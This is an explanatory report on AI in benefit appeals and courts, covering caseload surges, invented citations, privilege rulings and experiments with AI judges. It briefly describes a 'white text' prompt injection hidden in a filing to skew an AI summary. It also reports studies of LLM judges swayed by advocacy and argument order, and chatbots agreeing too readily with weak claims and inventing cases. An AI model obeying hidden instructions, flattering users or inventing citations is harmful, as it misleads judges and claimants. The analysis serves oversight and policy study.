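The largest problem is that AI may change which cases people file. Suppose 100 people would sue anyway and 8 would win. A chatbot then makes it easy for another 50 to sue, and 3 of them win. The success rate drops from 8% to 7.3%, even though nobody's case has got worse and three more people have won. Cohen-Sasson suggests this as one explanation. Another is that models add citations when judges want specific facts, and a third is that chatbots agree too readily with users who have weak claims.

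Case timing could also explain part of the gap. Flagged complaints became more common as AI use grew, so they are newer on average. The newer cases that have already finished are mostly ones that ended quickly, often by dismissal, while stronger ones are still pending.

In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) used prisoners as a comparison group to examine whether AI caused the rise in filings that Shah and Levy also found. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. Prisoners generally have much less access to chatbots, so this difference makes AI a more plausible explanation for the rise. The comparison does not show whether the people who represented themselves won.

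### Wrong advice and invented cases

Chatbots' legal advice used to be very poor. In a 2024 British study that Sargeant describes, four chatbots gave correct first answers to only 13% of questions about English law. A quarter of the answers were legally wrong, and about a fifth applied the law of the wrong country, usually the United States. Some left out time limits. The paid version of ChatGPT did much better than the free tools, so people with less money got worse advice.

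Models have improved greatly since then, but they still miss things in long legal tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which the best model met every requirement on only about a quarter of tasks. Those tasks are harder than a benefit appeal. The result is a stronger argument against handing a model a whole case than against asking it what a letter means.

Wrong answers are dangerous because people believe them. In another study in Sargeant's review, 15 American adults used Google's chatbot to deal with a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, and they did not notice that it invented cases and referred them to organisations that could not help. Two would have sent the output straight to the landlord as a statement of their rights.

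Invented citations are the easiest AI error for a court to detect. A language model can produce a plausible case name, year and quotation for a case that does not exist. By April 2026, such citations had revealed AI use by litigants without lawyers in at least 37 reported British cases. The true number of litigants using AI is certainly much higher, since accurate citations attract no attention.

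Courts and tribunals have responded differently to citations of nonexistent cases. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman appealing against a British tax penalty cited nine cases that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false and did not punish her, but she lost her appeal. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri court found that 22 of a self-represented man's 24 case citations were false and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal costs. Lawyers have less excuse for such errors. In 2025, a judge ordered a homeless man's barrister and the law centre that represented him to pay £2,000 each after his challenge to the London borough of Haringey cited five nonexistent cases. The barrister denied using AI.

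Most benefit claimants can avoid the problem by not citing case law. The man refused PIP needs to prove that he cannot cook standing up, and a precedent will not help him do that. If he wants to cite a case, he should first find it in a free public database and read it.

### Who else can read the conversation

A disability appeal involves private information, and the Czech study found that users often volunteered more about their health, families and money than their question required. The company that runs the chatbot may store these details. Unlike an individual with a free account, a charity can negotiate limits on storage for its own tool.

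The other side may also be able to demand a claimant's conversations with a chatbot. Attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps talks between lawyers and clients out of an opponent's hands, normally requires a lawyer. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) warns that even lawyers may lose the privilege for case details they send to a commercial model. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude were not privileged. The same month a court in Michigan, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over her ChatGPT material, relying on a different American rule that protects work a party does to prepare for a lawsuit.

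The two rulings are compatible, but they leave claimants uncertain, and neither binds courts elsewhere. The risk is small in an ordinary benefit appeal, because agencies seldom ask for a claimant's notes, but it is much greater in a fraud case. Someone who types "I did a few shifts for cash, do I have to mention it?" has created a record that investigators could look for.

### "No help at all"

People who build these tools usually answer such objections by saying that most claimants have nobody else to ask. A 2012 law removed most welfare benefit cases from legal aid in England and Wales, according to Policy in Practice's *Exploring the potential of administrative benefits data to evaluate the impact* (2026). Advicenow's *PIP mandatory reconsideration* says most people must do most or all of the work themselves. In Advicenow's survey, 22% of users said they would not have challenged the decision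 without the tool or guide, and another 17% said they might never have got round to it.

That is a good argument for tools that get people to appeal, because even a clumsy letter sent on time gives someone with a valid claim a chance they would not otherwise have. A tribunal that questions the claimant and applies the law itself can also make up for a badly argued appeal more easily than a federal judge reading a complaint can.

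The argument is weaker for tools that tell people whether they have a case. If a chatbot wrongly says that the man with 6 points has no chance, he will probably let the month pass. He would be worse off than if he had asked nobody and appealed out of annoyance, and the mistake would not appear in the tribunal's statistics or the developer's records.

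## When AI brings more appeals than tribunals can hear

A chatbot that persuades a hesitant claimant to appeal may help her, but it also adds to the tribunal's caseload. Claimants can now use AI to write in minutes a letter that once took an evening or a lawyer's help. The tribunal's work has not sped up as much, because someone still has to read the file, question the claimant and give reasons. The number and length of appeals can therefore grow faster than tribunals' capacity to decide them.

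A tribunal that receives 950 cases a month and decides 1,000 keeps up. If appeals rose 55%, it would receive about 1,470 a month, and its backlog would grow by about 470 a month, or some 5,700 in a year. If the tribunal took cases in order, someone who appealed at the end of that year would wait nearly six months for it to reach their case.

Longer filings can cause a backlog without any extra cases. If the average case takes 10% more of a judge's time, the same tribunal decides only about 909 cases a month. It still receives 950, so its backlog grows by about 490 cases a year.

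### Eighty-four possible surges

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for such surges in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to tax. They define "agentic flooding" as a rise in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and strains the service, and they count ordinary chatbots as agents.

A language model with web access listed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further rounds of AI searching and human checking reduced these to 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make the request easier, evidence that the requests had changed, and an official or another reputable source who attributed the change to AI. Nineteen of the cases involved courts and legal services, 10 involved complaints to regulators, and 9 involved benefits.

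Requests were longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. People mostly used chatbots to write text that they then submitted by hand. Some letters in the German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Changes in the law or the economy also affect how many people turn to government. And because the researchers kept only services with a reported surge, their data cannot show how common surges are.

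The third condition is a particular problem because it selects cases in which somebody already believes that AI is responsible. Schmitz and colleagues reply that, otherwise, officials in many countries would have to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news, and an agency may find it easier to blame chatbots than its own decisions. The collection is good evidence that AI-written text is reaching many public bodies, but much weaker evidence of how many of the requests would not exist without AI.

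### Where the 55% comes from

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, are one of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues, citing an article on the news site Legal Tribune Online, write that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. The judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung cites the same article in *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), but gives 55% as the rise in urgent applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia. An urgent application asks the court for a provisional order while the main dispute continues.

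Urgent applications are a small part of the courts' work. The state had 4,888 in 2024, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), so a 55% rise brings the total to about 7,600, fewer than in 2017. Ordinary lawsuits rose by 9.3%, from 60,671 to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Together, urgent applications and lawsuits grew by about 13%. A rise of that size would add fewer than 900 cases a year to the example tribunal's backlog, instead of 5,700.

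Urgent applications have grown much faster than lawsuits elsewhere too. The table adds figures for one of the state's courts, from Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), and for nationwide cases against Jobcentres (the offices that pay Germany's basic income support), from Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026).

| Cases | Urgent applications | Ordinary lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2025 | +55% | +9% |
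| Duisburg social court, 2025 | +53% | +10% |
| Against Jobcentres, January to July 2026 | +125% | +19% |

Chatbots may be part of the reason. The judges' association has seen them advise people to seek an urgent order before applying to the Jobcentre for the benefit. Others fail to mention that people must register as unemployed before they can receive unemployment benefit. Applicants often submit the chatbot's text unchecked and then ignore the court's requests for documents. Such applications will probably fail, but judges must still examine everything in them.

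The Duisburg court also thinks that AI caused much of its increase, which began in the second half of 2025. Many applicants had no lawyer, and judges regularly found invented rulings in their filings. But according to the same report, cases also increased because a regional authority had changed its practice on paying for assistants for children in nurseries. Most of the resulting disputes were urgent cases.

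In the state of Hesse, new social court cases rose by almost 20% in 2025, and the first quarter of 2026 was 46% above the same quarter a year earlier, according to Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026). The court's president blames the increase on a weak economy and rising living costs, and blames AI mainly for making individual cases longer. The breakdown by subject supports this explanation, because basic income cases rose by 42% while accident insurance cases did not rise, and both should have grown if easier drafting were the only cause. A reform of basic income support took effect only in July 2026, so it cannot explain these increases, though it may bring more.

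The federal government has been more cautious than the courts. When members of parliament asked whether AI-written filings were increasing in other branches of the court system, it said it had no concrete findings of a current increase (Bundestag, 2026).

The courts are under strain but still working. At Duisburg, orders in urgent cases rose from 246 to 387 in 2025, while full judgments fell from 636 to 574. The court also had about 6% less judge time than the year before, so urgent cases were not the only reason for the fall. Its backlog grew by 4.4%, but the average lawsuit took 13.65 months, about a month less than in 2024. In August 2026, the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with the newspaper taz that urgent cases could block the courts (Rath 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). If urgent applications keep doubling, the 2025 averages will be a poor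 guide to how long future cases take.

### More cases and more paper in American courts

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, and 46 million docket entries, which record filings, orders and hearings. Like Cohen-Sasson, they found that the self-represented share had risen from about 11% to almost 17%. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, whose average number rose from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

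Shah and Levy then counted the docket entries in the first 180 days of each case. By spring 2025, self-represented cases had 158% more entries per court than before ChatGPT. Entries per case had risen by 38%, so most of the growth came from the number of cases, which had nearly doubled. Cases with lawyers had 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

Courts still finished about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges have evidently absorbed the extra work so far, but the data cannot show whether they spent less time on each document. Outcomes also changed little. Judges dismissed 63% of the resolved cases, up from 60%, and 23% settled, up from 20%. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints in an AI style were dismissed more often, but self-represented cases as a whole have not become much weaker as a result.

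We can learn little about benefit appeals from these figures. In their conclusion, Shah and Levy list such appeals among the categories with the largest increases, but they classify reviews of Social Security disability decisions among the case types where the self-represented share barely changed. Cohen-Sasson found that this share fell in Social Security cases.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the study cannot prove AI caused the rise. Filings without lawyers began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Household debt was rising then, and people who fall behind on debts get sued. In Georgetown's reading of the same data, self-represented filings also grew 42% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. In 2025 the federal government dropped or weakened many consumer and civil rights cases that it might otherwise have pursued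 on people's behalf.

Shah and Levy say their study is descriptive and identifies no causal effect. The fall in the number of self-represented defendants weakens Georgetown's debt explanation, because people sued over debts are defendants. The retreat of federal enforcement fits the rise in plaintiffs better, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the new administration took office. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with prisoners also points to AI as one cause, without excluding the others.

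The two sides also disagree about AI detection. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 complaints, and the share it flagged rose from 0.1% before 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown objects that such tools make mistakes, especially on non-native speakers' writing, and that nobody had tested this one on legal text. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers that objection. But lawyers wrote a disproportionate share of the sample, so the result is weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy on complaints by people without a lawyer.

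Georgetown also objects to calling these litigants a "burden", since they had no other way to get help and companies use AI to file debt claims in bulk. That is a good reason not to blame the litigants, but courts still have to find time for the cases.

A rise in complaints to ombudsmen is harder to attribute to AI than a rise in lawsuits. Complaints are normally free and need no legal argument, so AI saves the complainant less work. A rise may instead follow a decline in the service, publicity about a scandal or a simpler online form. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, with no chatbot involved, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. An ombudsman can also usually decline to investigate a complaint, whereas a tribunal has to decide every valid appeal.

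### Who pays for shorter queues

| Response | What it reduces | Whom it can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Number of cases | People without spare money, including those with strong cases |
| Limits on filings per person | Repeat filings | People who receive one wrong decision after another |
| Page limits | Length | People who cannot tell which facts matter |
| In-person steps and identity checks | Automated and bulk filings | Disabled people, carers, shift workers and people without the right documents |
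| More staff | Waiting time | Nobody, but hiring takes years |
| AI triage | Time spent sorting cases | People whose case looks weak or unusual on paper |
| AI-written replies | Staff time per letter | People who believe a wrong reply and give up |

Governments favour fees and limits in an emergency because they can introduce them quickly. In 14 of the 84 cases, they had already made filing harder. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese officials blocked particular internet addresses from submitting to a public consultation. Benefit claimants in Germany pay nothing to go to a social court, but Hesse's court president wants to reconsider this. In November, Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reported a plan for a fee.

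From 2013, Britain charged workers up to £1,200 to take a claim through an employment tribunal. Claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise, which suggests that the fees deterred people with good cases as well as bad ones. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) because they denied people access to justice.

A fee that the court refunds to winners would better separate strong claims from weak ones. Suppose the fee is 30 euros and the dispute is over 50 euros. Someone with a 30% chance of winning can expect to gain 15 euros and lose 21, so she has no financial reason to file. With a 90% chance, she can expect to gain 45 euros and lose 3. But she needs 30 euros in advance and a realistic idea of her chances, and a person who asks for an urgent order because she cannot buy food may have neither.

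Limits on the number of filings target the few people who sue constantly. They fit automated decisions badly because a faulty program can send the same claimant a new wrong decision every month, and each may need its own appeal. Page limits do less damage, since a chatbot can shorten a letter as easily as it can lengthen one. In-person steps would stop software from filing on its own, but they would also stop a claimant who cannot leave a disabled child for a morning. Schmitz and colleagues expect some obstacles to weaken as AI improves. Those obstacles would then keep out only people without good AI tools.

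Hiring more staff would help tribunals hear more appeals without shutting anyone out. Bavaria's administrative courts received 57,792 cases in 2025, up from 30,388 in 2022. The state government considers them well prepared because it had increased their staff by about 60% since 2016, according to the Bayerischer Landtag. A government that starts hiring only when appeals surge will not have years to build up its staff. In the United States, only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

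Governments had introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments or detecting forged medical certificates. Software that sorts cases by urgency could help a court that receives hundreds of urgent applications, as long as a person reads the ones it ranks last. The next section discusses how accurate such tools are.

AI-written replies may not save much time. If an agency's chatbot answers a letter from a claimant's chatbot within a minute, the claimant can send another a minute later. Shah and Levy describe a similar arms race between litigants, in which both sides file more without settling more disputes.

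A better form could reduce the courts' work without making appeals more expensive. It could ask which decision the person objects to, whether she has already applied to the agency, what is wrong and which papers prove it. Asking whether she has already applied would catch many of the premature urgent applications that German judges complain about. The judges' association proposes online filing with assistance, modelled on the court offices where staff help people put a claim into writing. This suits social courts especially well, because they investigate the facts themselves and do not need pages of legal argument. The head of North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts has asked for simple applications and more dialogue, according to ntv's *Sags doch einfach!* (2026).

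### Claims that paperwork used to stop

Some of the new cases are valid claims that people would once have abandoned. The figures Sell reports come from two claimants' organisations and a lawyers' association. Germans filed about half a million objections to Jobcentre decisions in 2025, and between a quarter and a third of concluded objections led to at least a partial correction. If the Jobcentres closed about as many objections as they received, they corrected roughly 125,000 to 167,000 decisions. Of the successful objections, 51% succeeded because of an error or omission by the administration.

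If AI mainly helped people with hopeless cases, success rates should fall sharply as filings rise. In Saxony, claimants won 21.22% of the lawsuits that the social courts decided in 2025, down from 23.35% the year before, according to Medienservice Sachsen. At those rates, if rulings rose from 1,000 to 1,150, successes would still rise from about 234 to 244. The courts would do much more work for few additional wins, but those wins would matter a great deal to the claimants.

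Better first decisions would prevent appeals that nobody should have had to bring. After a 13% rise, the tribunal in the example receives about 1,070 cases a month. If a third succeed, and half of those succeed because of agency mistakes, about 180 cases a month are avoidable. Preventing half of them would reduce the intake to about 980, which the tribunal can handle. After a 55% rise, preventing the same share would still leave it with about 1,350.

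Correcting a faulty program reduces tribunals' work the most, since one correction prevents thousands of appeals. If chatbots had raised the share of Robodebt demands that reached the Australian tribunal from one in 2,000 to one in 50, the tribunal would have received nearly 16,000 cases with the same error instead of roughly 400. It could not have heard each one separately. British tribunals can choose a lead case and put related ones on hold until they have decided it. One hearing would then replace thousands, as long as the agency applied the ruling to everybody else.

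## What AI tools do for courts and tribunals

Even if a tribunal hears one lead case instead of thousands, someone still has to read the file, check the agency's figures and write the decision. Courts have started to use AI for parts of this work. The table lists four uses, starting with the one that replaces the least of the judge's judgment.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | How the judge can check it |
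|---|---|---|---|
| Organising the record | The appeal file | A timeline, index or summary | Open the pages it refers to, and read the file for what it left out |
| Checking sums and missing evidence | The rule, the agency's calculation and the documents | A new total and a list of gaps | Redo the sum and look for the missing paper |
| Questioning the agency's system | Code, a specification or a test version | Suspect lines, test cases and questions for the agency | Have the agency run the test case and answer in front of both sides |
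| Proposing the outcome | The whole file and the law | A draft decision with reasons | Decide the case independently |

### Organising the record

A disability appeal can run to hundreds of pages of forms, medical notes and letters, some of them copied several times. A language model can turn them into a timeline or a summary with page references. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax tribunal judge said he had used Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot available on judges' work computers, to summarise the documents. The dispute was about disclosure, and he decided it without a hearing. He checked the summaries and did not use the tool for legal research.

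Some courts use software to sort cases in bulk. When thousands of car owners appealed over diesel emissions, the higher regional court in Stuttgart used a program called OLGA to pick out details such as the engine type and group the appeals that raised the same issues. A tribunal could group appeals against demands from a faulty benefits program in the same way. Brazil's Supreme Court has a tool called MARIA that drafts summaries.

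The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers judges and tribunal members in England and Wales, lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI. It also says that judges must always read the underlying documents, so a summary can help them navigate a file but cannot replace reading it. They also may not put private information into a public chatbot, which rules out free tools for almost any benefit file.

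Reading the file matters because omissions from a summary are hard to spot. A judge can check a false statement if it has a page number, but nothing in the summary points to a letter that the model left out. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), an experiment described below, the trial judgments averaged 164,000 words, more than the model could take in at once. The researchers had it summarise them and then decide the case from its own summaries, and they acknowledge that this may have lost important details. Newer models can read files of that length whole, but a judge who reads only the summary may still miss details it leaves out.

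The guidance also warns about "white text", words in a document that a computer reads but a person cannot see. A party could hide an instruction to describe the other side's evidence as unreliable. Copying the document into a plain-text editor would normally reveal the hidden text.

### Checking sums and missing evidence

In the income example, a tool would receive the benefit rule, the agency's calculation and the documents in the file. The rule requires an income figure for each of the eight months the woman was on benefit. The tool would report that the file contains one annual total and no evidence of what she earned in any of those months. A judge can check this in a few minutes, and if it is correct, the agency has not proved the debt.

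*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of similar checking for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Language models extracted facts from 101 past cases, such as the filing date, the fee and whether the appellant had notified the public body. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was right on 98.6% of the yes-or-no questions and 98.1% of the others.

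Those averages can be misleading. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that labelled every appeal as on time would have been correct on that question for 96% of them. A tribunal should ask how many late appeals the tool caught and how many on-time appeals it wrongly labelled as late, since the second mistake could deprive someone of a hearing.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) examines what such checks might save in American food assistance. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefit if 6% or more of the money they pay out is wrong, so they want to catch errors before payment. The study simulated three ways of choosing what experienced staff should double-check. Staff could start with the cases a statistical model scores as risky, follow up specific discrepancies an AI system flags in the file, or do both.

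Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%, the risk scores brought 25 below that level, AI flags alone brought 19, and the combination brought 26. Where both the risk scores and the combination worked, the risk scores typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combination.

Chohlas-Wood did not use an AI system in this analysis. He assumed that one would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that checking a flag would take five minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time. He assumed that an ordinary check of one part of a case would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. An hour of checking flags would then correct about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). If one part in five contained an error, an hour of ordinary checks would correct 0.6 (6 × 0.2 × 0.5). Much of the saving therefore follows from the assumptions, although the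 combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when he varied them one at a time.

The simulation covers checks by the agency, not appeals, and leaves out people whom a state wrongly refused. But it separates errors that can be found in the file from those that cannot. AI could notice that a caseworker mistyped a wage from a payslip or ignored rent that the applicant had reported, but not that the applicant had a job nobody mentioned. A tribunal is better placed to find missing information because it can ask the claimant for the document, and she usually has a reason to bring it.

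### Questioning the agency's system

A judge can use AI to work out what to ask an agency about its software, even without seeing the code. In the income example, a model could suggest asking what income the program used for June, which document that figure came from, and what the demand would be if the claimant had earned the same total in other months. The true answers are 1,000, none and 4,000, which together show that the program ignores when people earn their money.

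If the court has the program's code, a model can use it to write a test case, as it could for a claimant's expert. The agency then runs the program on that test case, so the judge does not have to trust the model's reading of the code.

Both parties have to be able to see the questions a judge puts to an AI tool and the answers it gives. A judge who privately asks a chatbot about an agency's program and relies on its answers has collected evidence that neither party can contest. She could avoid this by sending the questions to both parties before the hearing, as tribunals already do when they ask for more documents. For anything beyond simple tests, courts still mostly turn to human experts, who may use AI themselves, as the Vienna court did over the credit score.

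### Proposing the outcome

Nevada's appeals tool goes furthest, reading the evidence and recommending a decision. The English guidance does not recommend using AI for legal research or analysis, on the grounds that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The US federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that cautions judges against delegating the decision itself to AI. The EU's AI Act treats systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, but not those that do purely administrative work. These rules also start in December 2027.

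The guidance on analysis may already be out of date for some legal questions. Posner and Saran's first experiment repeated a study in which 31 US federal judges had decided a mock appeal in a war-crimes case. The researchers had varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, though sympathy should not have affected the decision. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, decided the appeal 100 times. When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, the model upheld the conviction every time, compared with 40% of the judges. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, which the model never did.

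Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute. A woman had suffered $750,000 in damages for pain and disfigurement from a car accident, and the court had to choose between Nebraska law, which would give her the full amount, and Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000. In half the versions, a clear rule required the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, a looser test pointed to whichever state had the "most significant relationship" with the dispute, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both parties lived.

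| Decision-maker | Followed the expected law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 100% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 50% |

The judges seem to have disliked the cap, applying it in 31% of cases when the expected law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran doubt that every departure from the expected law was a mistake, because the looser test arguably lets a judge weigh other connections to a state. If we count only the four versions with the clear rule, the judges' average rises to about 77%. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

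GPT-4.1's result is the most useful one for a tribunal that is thinking of buying a tool. The model followed the looser test every time and the clear rule never, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. A judge's mistakes vary with the judge, but a model that misreads a rule can get every case under that rule wrong. (The next section takes up what happens when the agency's system misreads it too.)

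Both experiments gave the model the relevant law and settled facts, but benefit tribunals spend much of their time on disputed facts, such as whether a man can stand long enough to cook. Consistency can also be a fault when the statute requires judgment. A model that always applies the law rigidly would suit the monthly income rule better than a standard such as "medical necessity".

Writing a whole decision proved much harder for the 2025 models. Karp and colleagues gave three of them the 2025 exam that qualifies people to sit on the Polish appeal chamber, under the same time limits as human candidates. The models could search a library of statutes and past rulings. The written part asks for a reasoned judgment and has a pass mark of 50 out of 100. The official examining committee marked the models' written answers. The researchers then gave the same answers to GPT-4o, along with the marking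 criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave every model 0 out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. The committee found citations to provisions that did not exist and, in GPT-4.1's answer, a legal problem that was not in the case. At first glance, the answers had looked correct even to the committee.

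The marks are a poor guide to how current models would score. GPT-4.1 did best in this exam but got only half of the car-accident cases right, while GPT-5 got all of them right a few months later. The grading result is more worrying, because GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and still could not tell a poor judgment from a disqualifying one. A tribunal that wants one model to check another's drafts should first test the checker on drafts that contain known errors.

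Skilled argument can also sway an AI model acting as judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for the two sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. Depending on the judge, the better advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90% of the time. Good advocates sway human judges too, and hearings depend on judges being open to argument. But an agency can afford a better advocate, human or artificial, than a claimant using a free chatbot.

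Swapping the order of the two sides' arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. A judge can easily check for this by running the tool twice, once with the claimant's papers first and once with the agency's, and ignoring any recommendation that changes. A recommendation that stays the same may still be wrong, as GPT-4.1's were under the clear rule.

The safest way for a judge to use a proposed outcome is to decide the case first, then read the proposal as a second opinion. Caseworkers in Los Angeles got easy questions wrong when a chatbot suggested a wrong answer, and a judge who starts from a fluent draft could make the same mistake. Deciding first gives up much of the time the tool would have saved, but still saves some. Suppose an appeal takes five hours: two to read the file, one for the hearing and two to write the decision. If a tool halves the writing time, a tribunal that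 decided 1,000 cases a month can decide 1,250. That would absorb the 13% rise in appeals from the previous section, but not the 55% rise. Nevada's officials hoped for much larger savings, which would leave the referee about five minutes to compare a recommendation with the transcript.

### Judges' rulings with AI errors

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. Wingate later said that a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that the draft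 had reached the docket without his chambers' usual review.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Judge Henry Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, gave it the same date as the first and removed the first from public view. The new version still cited a case that does not exist. The appeals court could compare the two only because the state had attached a copy of the original to a later filing. On 22 October 2026 the court overturned the injunction Wingate had since granted, criticised it for misreading Supreme Court precedent and gave the case to another judge. It imposed no sanctions and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the state can enforce the law again in the meantime.

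The teachers and students who had won in front of Wingate lost the most, and now have to start again after 15 months. The errors came to light quickly because the losing side was a state government whose lawyers knew who the parties were. A benefit claimant without a lawyer would probably notice a stranger's name in her decision, but not an invented precedent.

Other judges besides Wingate have issued such rulings. In July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey, Julien Neals, withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations. An intern had used ChatGPT. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case from the same summer, a Georgia appeals court threw out an order that relied on nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it. Signing a party's draft is a particular risk when that party is an agency, because agencies write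 far more drafts than any claimant does.

In England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for everything that appears in their name, but the guidance does not generally oblige them to say how they prepared a judgment. A party who suspects that AI caused an error may therefore have no way to find out. The tax tribunal judge who used Copilot volunteered the information. Requiring a similar sentence in every decision that AI helped to draft would take judges almost no effort, though they might reasonably object that they do not have to list the textbooks or assistants they used.

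### Can courts examine these systems without AI?

Supporters of giving courts their own AI say that judges cannot examine a modern automated system unaided, and so end up accepting the agency's account of it. The strongest evidence for this comes from Britain's state-owned Post Office, which prosecuted people who ran its branches for thefts that its accounting software, Horizon, appeared to reveal. Courts convicted hundreds of them over more than a decade, although the software had faults that could create false shortfalls. Reading the statute more closely helped in Robodebt, but it would not have helped here because the error was in the program's figures.

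Sceptics reply that judges have always decided technical questions, from surgery to bridge design, by hearing experts and letting the other side cross-examine them. An expert gives evidence under oath, can explain how she reached her view and has a reputation to lose. A language model can't be cross-examined in the same way, since it will produce a new justification for whatever it said. In the Arkansas home-care case, lawyers found the software's faults by questioning people. The Horizon case also supports the sceptics, because in 2019 a High Court judge established the system's faults with an expert on each side and access to the internal error records of Fujitsu, which supplied the software.

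But that trial was expensive. The 555 claimants settled for £57.75 million, and about £46 million of it went on legal and funding costs. Nobody will spend anything close to that on a benefit demand for 4,000, and in an ordinary British benefit appeal there may be no one to cross-examine, because the department often does not send a representative. The alternative to a judge with an AI tool there is usually a judge with only the papers.

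The concern that judges will defer to AI tools is a good reason to keep the tools out of deciding the outcome. It is a weaker objection to a tool that produces a test case or a list of missing documents, because a judge can check those without trusting the tool. AI also helps a judge little if the agency withholds the material. In the Horizon trial, the error records were at least as important as the experts who read them.

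## When the reviewing AI repeats the agency's mistakes

An appeal protects people because the second decision-maker may notice what the first one missed. If an agency uses a language model to help refuse a claim and the tribunal uses another to check the refusal, this protection depends on the two models making mistakes on different cases. In the car-accident experiment, GPT-4.1 never applied the clear rule, so a tribunal relying on it would not have caught the same error by an agency that also used GPT-4.1.

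A shared error is a case that the agency's system and the reviewing AI both get wrong in the same way. Shared errors are hard to find because the two systems agree, just as they do when both are right, so nothing prompts anyone to look for a mistake.

### How many wrongful refusals survive review

Suppose the agency's system gets a share p1 of cases wrong and the reviewing AI gets a share p2 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in a share p1 × p2 of cases.

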